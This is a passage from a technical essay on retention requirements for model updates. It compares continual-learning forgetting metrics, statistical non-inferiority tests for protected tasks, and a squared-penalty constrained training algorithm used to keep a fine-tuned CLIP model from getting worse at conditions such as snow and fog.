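The average accuracy on the protected tasks rises by 1.7 points, backward transfer is +1.7 points, and the forgetting measure is −1.7 points. All three scores indicate that the old capabilities improved, but the update fails the requirement because accuracy on snow fell. Average accuracy as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it also includes the newest task, which makes the update look even better. If accuracy on fog goes from 40% to 60%, the mean of the four accuracies rises by 6.25 points.

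The scores also compare the new model with different earlier models. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task on which accuracy is 0.7 when the model first learns it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after three further tasks. Backward transfer measures the change from the initial 0.7, a loss of 0.2. The forgetting measure uses the peak of 0.8 and gives a loss of 0.3. Comparing the new model with the one just before the latest update gives a loss of 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5, and only this comparison isolates the effect of that update. The choice of reference can also change the sign. If accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and then to 0.75, backward transfer is +0.05, although the latest update lowered accuracy by 0.05.

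Researchers use the continual learning scores to rank methods. When two models have similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend the one with more transfer. Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with *intransigence*, the failure to learn a new task. They measure intransigence as the accuracy on the new task of a reference model trained on all the data together, minus the accuracy of the model that learned the tasks in sequence. In their view, reducing forgetting and intransigence calls for contradictory solutions, so every method has to trade one against the other.

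A pass condition doesn't allow that trade. Suppose update A raises accuracy on fog by 30 points and lowers it on snow by 0.5, while update B raises accuracy on fog by 4 points and lowers nothing. A score that weighted a point lost on a protected task ten times as heavily as a point gained on fog would still rank A higher, by 25 to 4. Under the requirement, the developer rejects A. Among updates that pass, the developer takes the one that does best on fog, regardless of how high its DevSafety score is. Li and colleagues chose their training settings in roughly this way, comparing retention ratios first and using target accuracy only to break ties.

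### Is this only a worst-case forgetting score?

A sceptic could say that model developmental safety is the forgetting measure with a maximum in place of the mean. As far as the number goes, this is almost right. The smallest improvement across the protected tasks is the largest loss with its sign reversed:

min over k of [Acc_k(new) − Acc_k(old)] = −max over k of [Acc_k(old) − Acc_k(new)]

If the old model is also the best earlier model on every task, the DevSafety score contains exactly the same information as a worst-case forgetting score. Computing it takes only a table of accuracies, so anyone with such a table could already have done it in 2018.

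The established "worst-case" scores differ from the requirement because they count temporary drops in accuracy and average over tasks. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) introduced two of them, *minimum accuracy* and *worst-case accuracy*, after testing models at every training step. It found that accuracy on old tasks often dropped sharply when training on a new task began and then recovered, and it named this the *stability gap*. Researchers who tested only at the end of each task had missed it. According to the formulas in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), minimum accuracy is the average of each old task's lowest accuracy over time. If the lowest values are 90% for rain and 50% for snow, the minimum accuracy is 70%. Worst-case accuracy also includes the newest task in the average. With three tasks, a 10-point rise on the newest offsets a 5-point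 fall in the minimum accuracy of the other two. These scores suit a model that people use while it is still learning. A carmaker that trains its models offline can ignore a temporary drop, but not lower accuracy on a task once training ends.

The sceptic's better argument concerns training. Even if the DevSafety score contains nothing new, Li and colleagues could say that they turned it from a measurement into a condition that the training has to satisfy. But Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had done this too. Their method, GEM, keeps a small memory M_k of examples from each earlier task and solves the following problem for each new example:

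minimise the loss on the new example, subject to loss(new model, M_k) ≤ loss(old model, M_k) for every earlier task k

The old model here is the network at the end of the previous task. The inequality is the same as in Definition 1, except that a handful of stored examples replaces the distribution D_k. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GEM, one of their comparison methods, is based on a similar idea.

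A constraint on only a few stored examples gives little assurance about expected loss, because a network can easily keep its loss low on ten snowy pictures while getting worse on snowy pictures in general. In GEM's experiments on small photographs, the network learned 20 tasks while storing 200 to 5,120 pictures in total, or 10 to 256 per task. Average accuracy rose from 48.7% with the smallest memory to 65.4% with the largest. Li and colleagues used 100 to 4,000 examples per protected task in their driving experiments.

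Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also enforced the inequality indirectly. They used gradient projection to adjust any step that would interfere with a memory, which works if the steps are small and the memory is representative. On rotated handwritten digits, after five passes through the data, their method, GEM, reached an average accuracy of 89% and a backward transfer of −2 points, compared with −40 points for the same network without protection. But a negative average means that accuracy on at least one task fell below its level when the network first learned that task. Li and colleagues would count this as a failure if the earlier accuracy were the old model's.

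Neither the score nor the inequality was new in 2024. Li and colleagues added the requirement that the inequality hold for unseen examples of every protected task, enough stored data to make that plausible, and a test that an update fails if it makes even one protected task worse. This is a modest change for someone comparing algorithms, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to release a model, because the update in the table above would have passed if judged by the continual learning averages.

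### Earlier requirements that a new version be no worse

#### The ideal continual learner

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, describe a learner that never forgets because it solves each new task only among the models that are already perfect on all the earlier ones. Under their assumptions, this is equivalent to minimising the loss on the new task subject to

L_i(w) ≤ c_i for every earlier task i

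where c_i is the lowest loss that any choice of parameters can reach on the stored data for task i. Definition 1 uses the old model's loss instead, which is usually higher.

This difference determines whether the learner can make progress when tasks conflict. Peng and colleagues assume that at least one model is optimal on all tasks at once. They warn that without such a model, the learner may become "obsessed with the past". In a small version of their example, the model has two parameters whose sum is s, and its loss is (s − 1)² on the old task and (s − 2)² on the new one. Only s = 1 solves the old task perfectly, so the ideal learner keeps s at 1, and its loss on the new task stays at 1 however long it trains.

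Now suppose an imperfect old model has s = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 on the old task and 1.44 on the new one. Definition 1 allows any new model with a loss of at most 0.04 on the old task, which means any s between 0.8 and 1.2. At s = 1.2, the loss on the old task is unchanged, and the loss on the new task has fallen to 0.64. This improvement is possible because the old model was imperfect. If it had been perfect, Definition 1 would have been as restrictive as the ideal learner, so a developer should expect strict retention to become harder as the protected capabilities improve.

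Peng and colleagues call their learner "not realizable" at the current stage of research. It would have to keep track of every optimal model, and even checking whether several tasks share an optimal model is computationally intractable in general. They also define a relaxed version that adds a tolerance to each c_i, to allow for the difference between the loss on a sample and the expected loss. This tolerance is small only if each task has far more than n log n examples, where n is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, n log n is about 14 million, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for a network fine-tuned on a few thousand pictures.

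#### Limits on churn

*Predictive churn* is the share of examples on which the old and new models give different answers. Goh and colleagues proposed limiting it during training, using the deployed model as the reference, to reduce the cost of testing. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If the two models disagree on only 5% of the examples, the new model is right every time they disagree, and labelling a dozen or so disagreements is enough to establish that it is better. If they disagree on 55%, the company needs to label nearly 1,000.

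A developer can measure churn without knowing the correct answers, using unlabelled pictures, which are usually cheap. But churn includes corrected mistakes as well as new ones. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) uses the term more narrowly for negative flips, which are errors on examples that the previous model got right. Its method reduces them by keeping the old model and combining its predictions with the new one's.

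Accuracy gives only an upper limit on churn. Two models agree wherever both are right, so their churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows. With accuracies of 90% and 91%, the limit is 19%. Actual churn may be far lower, since repeating a fully deterministic training procedure gives zero churn, however inaccurate the model is.

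A limit on overall churn protects common conditions better than rare ones. The driving test set has 8,873 pictures, so a 2% limit allows 177 changed answers. If all of them were new mistakes on snowy pictures, accuracy on snow would fall by 23 percentage points. The same limit would block an update that corrected 300 mistakes and introduced none. A developer could limit churn separately for each condition, but each of those limits would still restrict improvements as well as losses.

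#### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions and receives rewards. A *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, and the policy's performance ρ is the total reward it can expect, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user picks a performance floor ρ₋ and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm then guarantees that

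Pr(it returns a policy with ρ < ρ₋) ≤ δ

In their experiments, the researchers set the floor to the initial policy's estimated performance and δ to 5%, so the guarantee amounts to "probably no worse than before". If that estimate is too low, the new policy can be slightly worse than the old one without violating the guarantee.

The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test data. If the bound reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". It tests only one candidate because a bad policy can pass each test with probability δ. With two candidates, the chance that at least one bad policy passes could be as high as 2δ.

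Thomas and colleagues tried this on a small grid world, on a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and on advertising data from a large company. The algorithm never approved a policy below the floor in the grid world or the advertising task. In the car problem, it approved one in fewer than 0.6% of cases, well under the permitted 5%. But the algorithm could need a lot of data. In the car problem, the version that made no simplifying assumptions needed 900 recorded attempts before it produced an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. A version based on an approximate confidence bound could produce one with as few as 50.

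Thomas and colleagues accept an update only if the data support it to a stated level of confidence. This is stronger than the DevSafety test, where a score of zero or more is a single measurement and Li and colleagues attach no error probability to it. But Thomas and colleagues' guarantee is weaker in another respect, because it covers only the overall average reward. An advertising policy could serve one group of visitors worse and still pass if it gained enough from the others.

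The guarantee also covers only one update at a time. The original paper stated that over k rounds the chance of ever accepting a policy below the floor is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1. With δ at 5%, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty. Thomas notes that the bound may not be tight, so the true risk could be lower.

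## How many examples it takes to show that nothing was lost

A DevSafety score comes with no error probability, and it can be zero or higher by luck even when the model has got worse. In the driving data, the test set for parking lots has 49 pictures. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model fail on 2% of all parking lots, all of which the old model recognised, and changes nothing else. The chance that none of the 49 pictures shows such a parking lot is 0.98^49, or about 37%, and in that case the measured loss would be zero although the true loss is 2 percentage points.

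The examples used in training are even weaker evidence that nothing was lost. A *retention constraint* requires that the new model's loss on a set of stored pictures be no higher than the old model's, and training can satisfy it partly by memorising those pictures.

### What Lemma 2 guarantees

Li and colleagues work out how far the true loss can exceed the loss on the stored examples. Under their Lemma 2, with probability at least 1 − δ, every protected task k satisfies

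true increase in loss ≤ measured increase in loss + 4C/n_k^α + 2√(ln(2m/δ)/(2n_k))

The true increase is the difference in expected loss from Definition 1, and the measured increase is the same difference computed on the n_k stored examples. If training has met the constraint, the measured increase is zero or less, so the other two terms bound the true increase.

The last term covers the luck of the draw, meaning that the stored pictures may be easier or harder than usual. It shrinks with the square root of n_k, so halving it takes four times as many pictures. The number of protected tasks, m, appears inside a logarithm because the proof divides the error probability δ equally among the tasks. The factor of 2 in front is there because the stored pictures can misrepresent both the old model and the new one. With five protected tasks and 95% confidence, so that δ is 0.05, the term has these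 values if the loss is the error rate:

| Stored examples per task | Sampling term (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 |
| 4,000 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 106,000 | 1.0 |

Even with 4,000 examples per task, the most in the driving experiments, this term alone means that a model that meets every constraint exactly could still be 5 points worse at snow. To reduce the term to 1 point, Li and colleagues would need about 106,000 pictures for each condition, more than twice the number in the whole weather training set. Protecting more tasks requires far fewer extra examples per task than making the estimate more precise. With 364 protected tasks and 4,000 examples each, the term is 6.9 points.

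The middle term, 4C/n_k^α, covers memorisation. It depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of the model family, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise. To test this, one could toss a coin for each stored picture and then look for parameters that give a high loss on the heads and a low loss on the tails. If some parameters can match almost any pattern of tosses, a low loss on the stored pictures is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones. Li and colleagues assume that this complexity is at most C/n^α and note that α is 0.5 for most kinds of model, but they give no value of C for CLIP. If C were 1, the term would add 6.3 points at 4,000 examples. But a model as large as CLIP may well be able to memorise all 4,000 pictures with arbitrary labels, in which case the term would be close to 2, or 200 points, and the lemma would guarantee nothing.

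The lemma also assumes a loss between 0 and 1. The error rate meets this assumption, but training constrains cross-entropy, which can be far larger than 1. With CLIP's similarities between −1 and 1, a temperature of 0.05 and six labels, cross-entropy can reach about 41.6. If the lemma is rescaled to that range, its sampling term at 4,000 examples allows cross-entropy to increase by about 2.1, three times the cross-entropy of giving two labels equal probability. Someone could apply the lemma to the error rate instead, but would then have to measure the error rate on the stored pictures, because it can rise even when the constraint on cross-entropy is met.

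So the lemma supports the general claim that more stored examples make retention more likely, which the driving experiments bear out, but it can't certify a particular model. Evaluators can get a much tighter limit from *held-out* examples, which played no part in training or in choosing the model. The memorisation term then disappears. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use such a limit as part of a method that certifies whole regions of parameters. For a score that lies between a and b on every example, they add a margin of

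(b − a) × √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

where N is the number of held-out examples and β is the accepted chance of error. An unbounded loss has no such margin, so they cap cross-entropy at a fixed value first. The cap has a cost, because the guarantee no longer covers any worsening beyond it.

When an evaluator compares two models by accuracy, each picture contributes −1, 0 or +1, so b − a is 2. With 769 snowy pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is 8.8 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 60,000 pictures. The formula gives such a wide margin because it has to hold even if the two models disagree on every picture. After an ordinary update, the models agree on most pictures, and a test that accounts for this agreement needs far fewer pictures.

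### Rejecting a model that has lost nothing

Small test sets also produce the opposite error, rejecting a model that has lost nothing. Suppose the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one on each of five protected tasks, and the five measured differences are independent. Ignoring ties, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the probability that all five are non-negative is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The strict DevSafety test would reject this model 97% of the time. With 364 tasks, the chance of passing is about 1 in 10^110.

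Ties make passing easier, and they are most common when test sets are small. If exactly two answers change on each task, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a task avoids a measured loss 75% of the time, and all five tasks do so 24% of the time. If the test sets are so small that no answers change, the model always passes.

To pass the strict test reliably, a model has to be better than the old one on every protected task. If about 2% of the answers change on each of five test sets of 769 pictures, the model needs a true gain of about 1.2 points on each task to pass all five 95% of the time. A retention ratio near 100% on large test sets therefore suggests that training improved performance on the protected tasks rather than just preserving it.

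### A paired test with a tolerance

Evaluators can control both errors with a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't meaningfully worse than an established one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes the test for classifiers. The evaluator chooses a tolerance in advance and starts by assuming that the new model is worse by at least that much. The update passes only if the held-out examples make this assumption implausible, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

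Both models should label the same pictures, because then only the pictures on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Here is an invented result for the 769 snowy test pictures:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 565 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 5 | 187 |

There are 12 negative flips and 5 gains. With b for the negative flips, c for the gains and N for the number of pictures, the measured loss is (b − c)/N = 7/769, or 0.9 points. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the luck in that figure, is

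√{[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²]/N}

which comes to 0.54 points. For a one-sided 95% limit, the evaluator adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss and gets 1.8 points. If the tolerance is 1 point, the update fails, because a true loss of more than 1 point is still plausible. With a tolerance of 2 points, it would have passed.

An evaluator with only the two accuracies, 75.0% and 74.1%, would have to treat them as if they came from separate sets of pictures, which would make the standard error 2.2 points and the limit about 4.6. Pairing only requires keeping a record of each answer.

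#### Finding no significant loss is weaker evidence

A more familiar test starts from the opposite assumption, that nothing has changed, and flags a loss only if the data contradict it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check language models that engineers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. If accuracy is unchanged, a changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of 12 or more losses among 17 changed answers is then 7.2%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test does not flag a loss on snow.

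The same 769 pictures are thus too few to show either that the model is worse or that it is no more than 1 point worse. A developer who counts the lack of a statistically significant loss as a pass has an incentive to use small test sets, since hardly any loss is significant on 43 foggy pictures.

The alarm test works well when there is plenty of data. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose accuracy had fallen by 0.79 points across several sets of questions. A loss of this size was hard to distinguish from noise when the two accuracies were treated as independent, but when they compared the models' answers one by one, they found that chance alone would produce such a result about twice in 100,000 tries. They also warn that rounding errors can make the same language model answer differently on different hardware, or when a server processes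 a request alongside different ones. An evaluator should therefore run the old and new models under the same conditions rather than reuse the old model's saved answers.

With so few flips, the result also depends on the calculation method. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) suggests having more than about 25 flips in each direction before relying on the usual approximation to the alarm test. For 12 negative and 5 positive flips, the approximation gives 4.5%, but the exact answer is 7.2%, which is on the other side of the threshold. The 1.8-point limit relies on a similar approximation. A cautious evaluator can ignore the five gains and compute an exact limit on negative flips alone, since accuracy can't fall by more than the negative flip rate. For 12 negative flips in 769 examples, that limit is about 2.5 points.

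### How many pictures the test needs

A developer can work out the size of the test set beforehand. Hong and colleagues give the approximation

N ≈ (1.645 + z)² × V/(tolerance + true gain)²

V is the variance of the difference on a single picture, roughly the share of pictures on which one model is right and the other wrong. The value of z depends on the *power*, the chance that an acceptable model passes. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

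Suppose that share is 2.2%, as in the snow example, and the new model is exactly as good as the old one. Showing this to within 1 point with 90% power takes about 1,900 snowy pictures. With only 769, the model would pass about three times in five. Halving the tolerance raises the number needed to about 7,600. A larger share of flips also raises it. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, about a fifth of the HellaSwag answers flipped in one direction or the other, so a test with a 1-point tolerance would need about 18,000 questions.

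If the tolerance is zero and the two models are equally good, the denominator is zero, so no test set is large enough. With zero tolerance, the developer can show that nothing was lost only if the new model is truly better. If its true gain is 1 point, the developer again needs about 1,900 pictures. This is a strong practical reason to state a small tolerance, even for a developer who would prefer to allow no loss.

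Pictures that both models get right, or both get wrong, hardly affect the result. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out examples that are unlikely to flip, and they shortened MMLU-Pro, a broad collection of exam questions, by almost half while keeping most of the flips. An evaluator who does this in a non-inferiority test must still divide the net loss by the original number of questions, because dividing by the smaller number would make the loss look almost twice as large.

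### Several protected tasks

The update should be accepted only if every protected task passes its own test. Each test can then keep a 5% error rate, however many tasks there are. Suppose performance on snow has dropped by more than the tolerance. The snow test passes by mistake at most 5% of the time, and the update can't be accepted unless that test passes, so the chance of wrongly accepting the update is also at most 5%. Running many tests usually requires making each one stricter, because the chance that at least one passes by luck grows with the number of tests, but that isn't necessary here because all of them must pass.

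Requiring a model to pass every test can lead to more acceptable models being rejected. If an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. If the tests are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 50%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

Testing on more pictures can restore the overall power, and the number needed per task grows slowly as tasks are added. With the same 2.2% share of flips and 1-point tolerance, a developer who wants an unchanged model to pass every test 90% of the time needs about 1,900 pictures for one task, 3,000 per task for five tasks, and 5,700 per task for 364 tasks. I estimate from the split Li and colleagues used that their scene-recognition test set has only about 600 to 1,000 pictures of each kind of place.

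### Rare capabilities

A small test set can only put a loose limit on how much was lost. Suppose the test set has 43 foggy pictures and the new model has no negative flips on them, meaning it gets right every one that the old model got right. If the true negative flip rate were 6.7%, this would still happen 5% of the time, so the evaluator can claim only that accuracy on foggy pictures hasn't fallen by more than 6.7 points. Lowering that limit to 1 point takes 299 foggy pictures with no negative flips, or about 470 with one. About one picture in 500 in the driving data shows fog, so finding 299 by collecting pictures at random would take about 150,000 pictures.

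Searching for foggy examples takes less work, but it can change what the test measures. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stress that their guarantee requires independent random examples from the target distribution, which rules out picking examples by a convenient rule. Photographs with "foggy" in the caption probably show thicker and more picturesque fog than a car's camera usually meets. Sending cars out on days with a fog warning would give a better sample, although it would still miss unexpected fog.

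Merging fog with snow into a single "poor visibility" task gives 812 test pictures, but 769 of them show snow, so the result would be almost no evidence about fog. It is more honest to set a wider tolerance for fog, or to record that retention on fog hasn't been shown and let whoever approves the release decide whether that matters. A short list of foggy scenes that the model must always get right can't show retention on fog in general.

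### Pictures that come in groups

All these calculations treat the pictures as independent, but 20 pictures from one snowy drive share the same street, light and dirt on the lens. If the new model fails on one, it will probably fail on others.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect in simulations. In one, 50 groups each contributed between 100 and 300 observations, with strong correlation within each group, and the classifier recognised 70% of positive cases. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, but the true one was 5.0. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 20% of the time. Using 200 groups instead of 50 didn't help, because the formula was still wrong by the same factor.

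They remedy this by treating each group as the unit of evidence. The evaluator adds up the gains and losses within each drive and computes the standard error from how much these totals vary between drives. Suppose the 12 negative flips on snow came from three drives with four each, and the five gains came from five other drives. The standard error would then rise from 0.54 to about 0.95 points, and the limit on the loss from 1.8 to about 2.5 points. With so few drives, even that limit is rough.

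Grouping also raises the number of examples needed. In another simulation with groups of 100, Hong and colleagues planned a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. They calculated that the test needed 7,200 observations for 80% power and 10,000 for 90%. When they ran the test 1,000 times at each size, the candidate passed 80.2% of the time with 7,200 observations and 91.4% with 10,000.

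### Using the test set more than once

If the snow test fails, the engineers will probably adjust the training and try again. Each new attempt on the same pictures is another chance to pass by luck. If ten models are all worse by exactly the tolerance and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. If the engineers see which snowy pictures flipped, they can also fix those without fixing the rest of the problem.

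The simplest protection is to make every choice on the validation set and use the test set once, as Thomas and colleagues do with their single candidate. If new pictures are too expensive for that, the developer can plan for a fixed number of attempts and divide the 5% among them. With ten planned attempts, each gets 0.5%, and the limit in the snow example rises from 1.8 to 2.3 points.

This simple division is enough if the ten models exist before the first test, but not always if each result influences the next model. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) handles this case by restricting what the developer learns, for instance to whether the update passed. The models the developer might submit then form a tree, with one possible first model, two possible second models (depending on the first result) and four possible third models, making seven over three rounds.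 Dividing the error probability among all seven is safe but wasteful, especially since successive versions usually share much of their training data and behave alike. The paper's procedures waste less by passing an approved update's share of the error probability on to later updates.

A tolerance also applies separately to each update, so ten updates that each lose just under 1 point can together lose almost 10. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations of medical software that this gradual decline, known as *bio-creep*, occurred regularly under approval rules that didn't control the error rate.

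### When conditions change

A confidence limit accounts for chance in which pictures were drawn from a source, but not for a change in the source, such as a new camera or a first winter in another country. Comparing two models on the same pictures helps somewhat, because a harder winter lowers the accuracy of both. It doesn't help if the new model is weaker on the pictures that become more common, as in the earlier example of snow at night. In that case, a larger test set with the old mix of day and night pictures would make the evaluator more confident in a wrong conclusion.

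Changes like this also undermine the corrections for repeated testing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that methods for limiting errors over a long series of approvals work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A carmaker can reduce the risk by testing on recent pictures and by running the new model alongside the old one for some weeks before it controls anything. Each picture then gives a paired comparison under current conditions, though someone still has to label the pictures, and a summer trial won't show how the models compare in snow.

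## Training a model under retention constraints

A test on held-out pictures can only accept or reject a finished model. If the snow test keeps rejecting, the engineers need a way of training that is more likely to produce a model that passes. Li and colleagues train the new model by solving this problem:

minimise F(w), subject to h_k(w) ≤ 0 for every k = 1, …, m

F(w) is the target loss of a model with parameters w. For protected task k, h_k(w) is the model's average loss on the task's stored examples minus the old model's average loss on them. Each inequality h_k(w) ≤ 0 is one retention constraint. A positive h_k(w) is a *violation*, and its size is the increase in loss.

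In the driving experiments, F is CLIP's contrastive loss on captioned pictures of the target condition, and each h_k measures cross-entropy on labelled pictures of one protected condition. If the probability of the correct label fell by about 3% on every stored snowy picture, for example from 0.90 to 0.87, the violation on snow would be 0.03.

The old model satisfies every constraint, so training can start from a permitted point. But neither F nor the constraints are convex (bowl-shaped), so no practical method is guaranteed to find the best permitted model. Each h_k is also an average over as many as 4,000 pictures, too many to process at every step, and there may be hundreds of constraints.

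### Why one fixed weight on old data fails

The simplest approach is to add the protected losses to the target loss, all multiplied by the same weight. A small invented example shows what goes wrong. A model has two parameters, x and y, which are both zero in the old model. The target loss is −x − y, so raising either parameter helps the target. The changes in the protected losses are

h_snow = x² − 0.2x and h_rain = y² + 2y

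The snow constraint limits x to between 0 and 0.2, and the rain constraint limits y to between −2 and 0. The best permitted model therefore has x = 0.2 and y = 0, with a target loss of −0.2. The table compares it with the models that minimise the target loss plus a fixed weight times the sum of h_snow and h_rain.

| Fixed weight | x | y | Change in snow loss | Change in rain loss | Target loss (old model: 0) |
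|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | +0.99 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.24 | −0.75 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.99 | +0.7 |
| Best permitted model | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

No fixed weight works here. Any weight below 5 makes the model worse at snow, and any weight of 5 or more makes it worse at the target than the old model was. The weight needed for snow also applies to rain, where it trains the model to become better than required, which makes it worse at the target.

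Li and colleagues' fixed-weight updates for fog, described earlier, show the same pattern. The smallest weight made the model worse at clear weather, and a weight a hundred times larger made it worse at both clear weather and fog. A weight in between lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on clear weather and 6.0 points on fog. In scene recognition, which had 364 protected tasks, even a weight of 10,000 made the model worse at 35 of them.

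Two separate weights would solve the invented example. With a weight of 5 on snow and 0.5 on rain, the minimum lies exactly at x = 0.2 and y = 0. But the engineers don't know these weights beforehand, and they can't search by hand for 364 of them. Instead, the training procedure can adjust each weight as it goes.

### The squared-penalty algorithm

Li and colleagues replace the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

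minimise F(w) + (1/m) × Σ (β/2) × max(h_k(w), 0)²

The sum runs over the m protected tasks, and the engineers choose the *penalty factor* β. The penalty is zero for any task whose loss hasn't risen, and it grows with the square of the violation. In the gradient, the loss on task k has a weight of β × max(h_k, 0), before the division by m. With a penalty factor of 200, a violation of 0.03 gives a weight of 6, and a violation of 0.01 gives a weight of 2. Without a violation, the weight is 0 and the task has no influence on that step.

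Each training step has five parts:

1. The program draws a batch of target pictures with captions, a sample of the protected tasks, and a few stored examples for each of those tasks.
2. It runs the new model on the stored examples and subtracts the old model's losses on them. The average difference is a rough estimate of h_k.
3. It blends this estimate into a moving average for the task.
4. It multiplies the moving average by β to get the task's weight, or sets the weight to zero if the average is negative.
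5. It adds the weighted gradients of the protected tasks to the gradient of the target loss, smooths the total with the gradients of earlier steps, and shifts the parameters.

For driving, Li and colleagues trained for 24,000 steps, using ten examples from every protected task at each step. For scene recognition, they sampled 240 of the 364 protected tasks at each step and used two examples from each. A task left out of a step keeps its moving average until it is sampled again.

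The moving average corrects a bias that comes from ignoring negative values. Suppose the loss on snow hasn't changed at all, but an estimate from ten pictures comes out at +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The negative estimates give a weight of 0, and with β = 200 the positive ones give 20. On average the program would put a weight of 10 on a constraint that the model doesn't violate. Averaging over steps brings the estimates closer to the true value of zero, and so reduces this unwanted weight. The update is

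new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × latest estimate

Li and colleagues tried values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for γ. If the model did not change, the moving average would fluctuate about half as much as a single estimate with γ = 0.4, and about 82% as much with γ = 0.8. A smaller γ makes the weight steadier but slower to respond when the model starts to get worse at snow. The contrastive loss raises the same difficulty because it contains the logarithm of an average over many pictures and captions, so the algorithm also keeps moving averages for each target picture.

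The new model starts out identical to the old one, so every h_k is zero and the first step trains on the target alone. A protected loss gets a nonzero weight once it rises above the old model's. In a run that targeted fog, Li and colleagues found that all the weights gradually fell to zero during training. So by the end, the protected losses were no higher than the old model's, as measured by the moving averages, and the penalty no longer affected training.

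They also tried starting with a small β and raising it during training, which in theory might be faster. This gave a lower retention ratio and lower accuracy on fog than a constant β. They guess that the model moves too far from the permitted region while β is small and can't easily return. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

### What the convergence theorem promises

For problems of this kind, mathematicians usually settle for proving that an algorithm reaches a *stationary point*, where no small permitted change improves the target to first order. The exact conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, are that there are weights λ_k ≥ 0 such that

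- ∇F(w) + Σ λ_k ∇h_k(w) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient, so the pull of the target cancels against the weighted pulls of the constraints;
- h_k(w) ≤ 0 for every task;
- λ_k × h_k(w) = 0, so only a constraint that has reached its limit has a weight.

In the invented example, the point x = 0.2, y = 0 meets all three conditions with the weights 5 and 0.5.

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a number of steps that suffices to find an approximate stationary point. If the algorithm runs for a number of steps proportional to 1/(ε⁷δ³) and the engineers pick one of the models it passed through at random, that model satisfies each stationarity condition to within ε in expectation, and the expected size of its constraint violations is at most ε. Because the exponent on ε is 7, halving ε takes 128 times as many steps. For ordinary training without constraints, the usual exponent is 4, so halving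 the error takes 16 times as many. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is slower than the best one known for stochastic constrained problems.

The theorem assumes that the losses change smoothly with the parameters, that the random estimates have limited variance, and that the starting model satisfies the constraints, which the old model always does. The fourth, more demanding assumption is that whenever the model violates some constraints, their combined pull back towards the permitted region has a length of at least δ times the size of the violations, for some fixed δ above zero.

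Two tasks can break this condition when their gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the model violates the snow and rain constraints by 0.03 each, and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.1). The sum of the gradients, weighted by the violations, is 0.03 × (0, 0.1), which has a length of 0.003. The vector of violations has a length of about 0.042, so δ can be at most 0.07. If the second gradient were exactly (−1, 0), the two would cancel, and the penalty would not push the model to reduce either violation. Nobody can check this condition in advance because it has to hold along whatever path training takes.

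Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem leaves several things open for someone judging an update:

- It doesn't promise that the new model is the best permitted one, or even that it recognises fog better than the old model.
- The limit on violations applies to the average over many runs. An expected violation of 0.01 is compatible with one run in ten ending at 0.1.
- It concerns cross-entropy on the stored examples. Accuracy can still fall, and so can performance on new pictures.
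- It gives only the order of the number of steps, so nobody can read off how long a particular CLIP model has to train.

The experiments also depart from the conditions of the proof. The proof requires a γ that shrinks roughly with the fourth power of ε, far below the 0.4 to 0.8 that Li and colleagues used. They also trained with the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter, instead of the simpler update they analysed. The proof assumes that the change in cross-entropy is at most 2, but at a temperature of 0.05 it can be much larger. Raising this limit would change only the constants. The theorem is a reason to expect that the design is sound, but the evidence that it works on CLIP has to come from measurements.

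### Task-dependent heads

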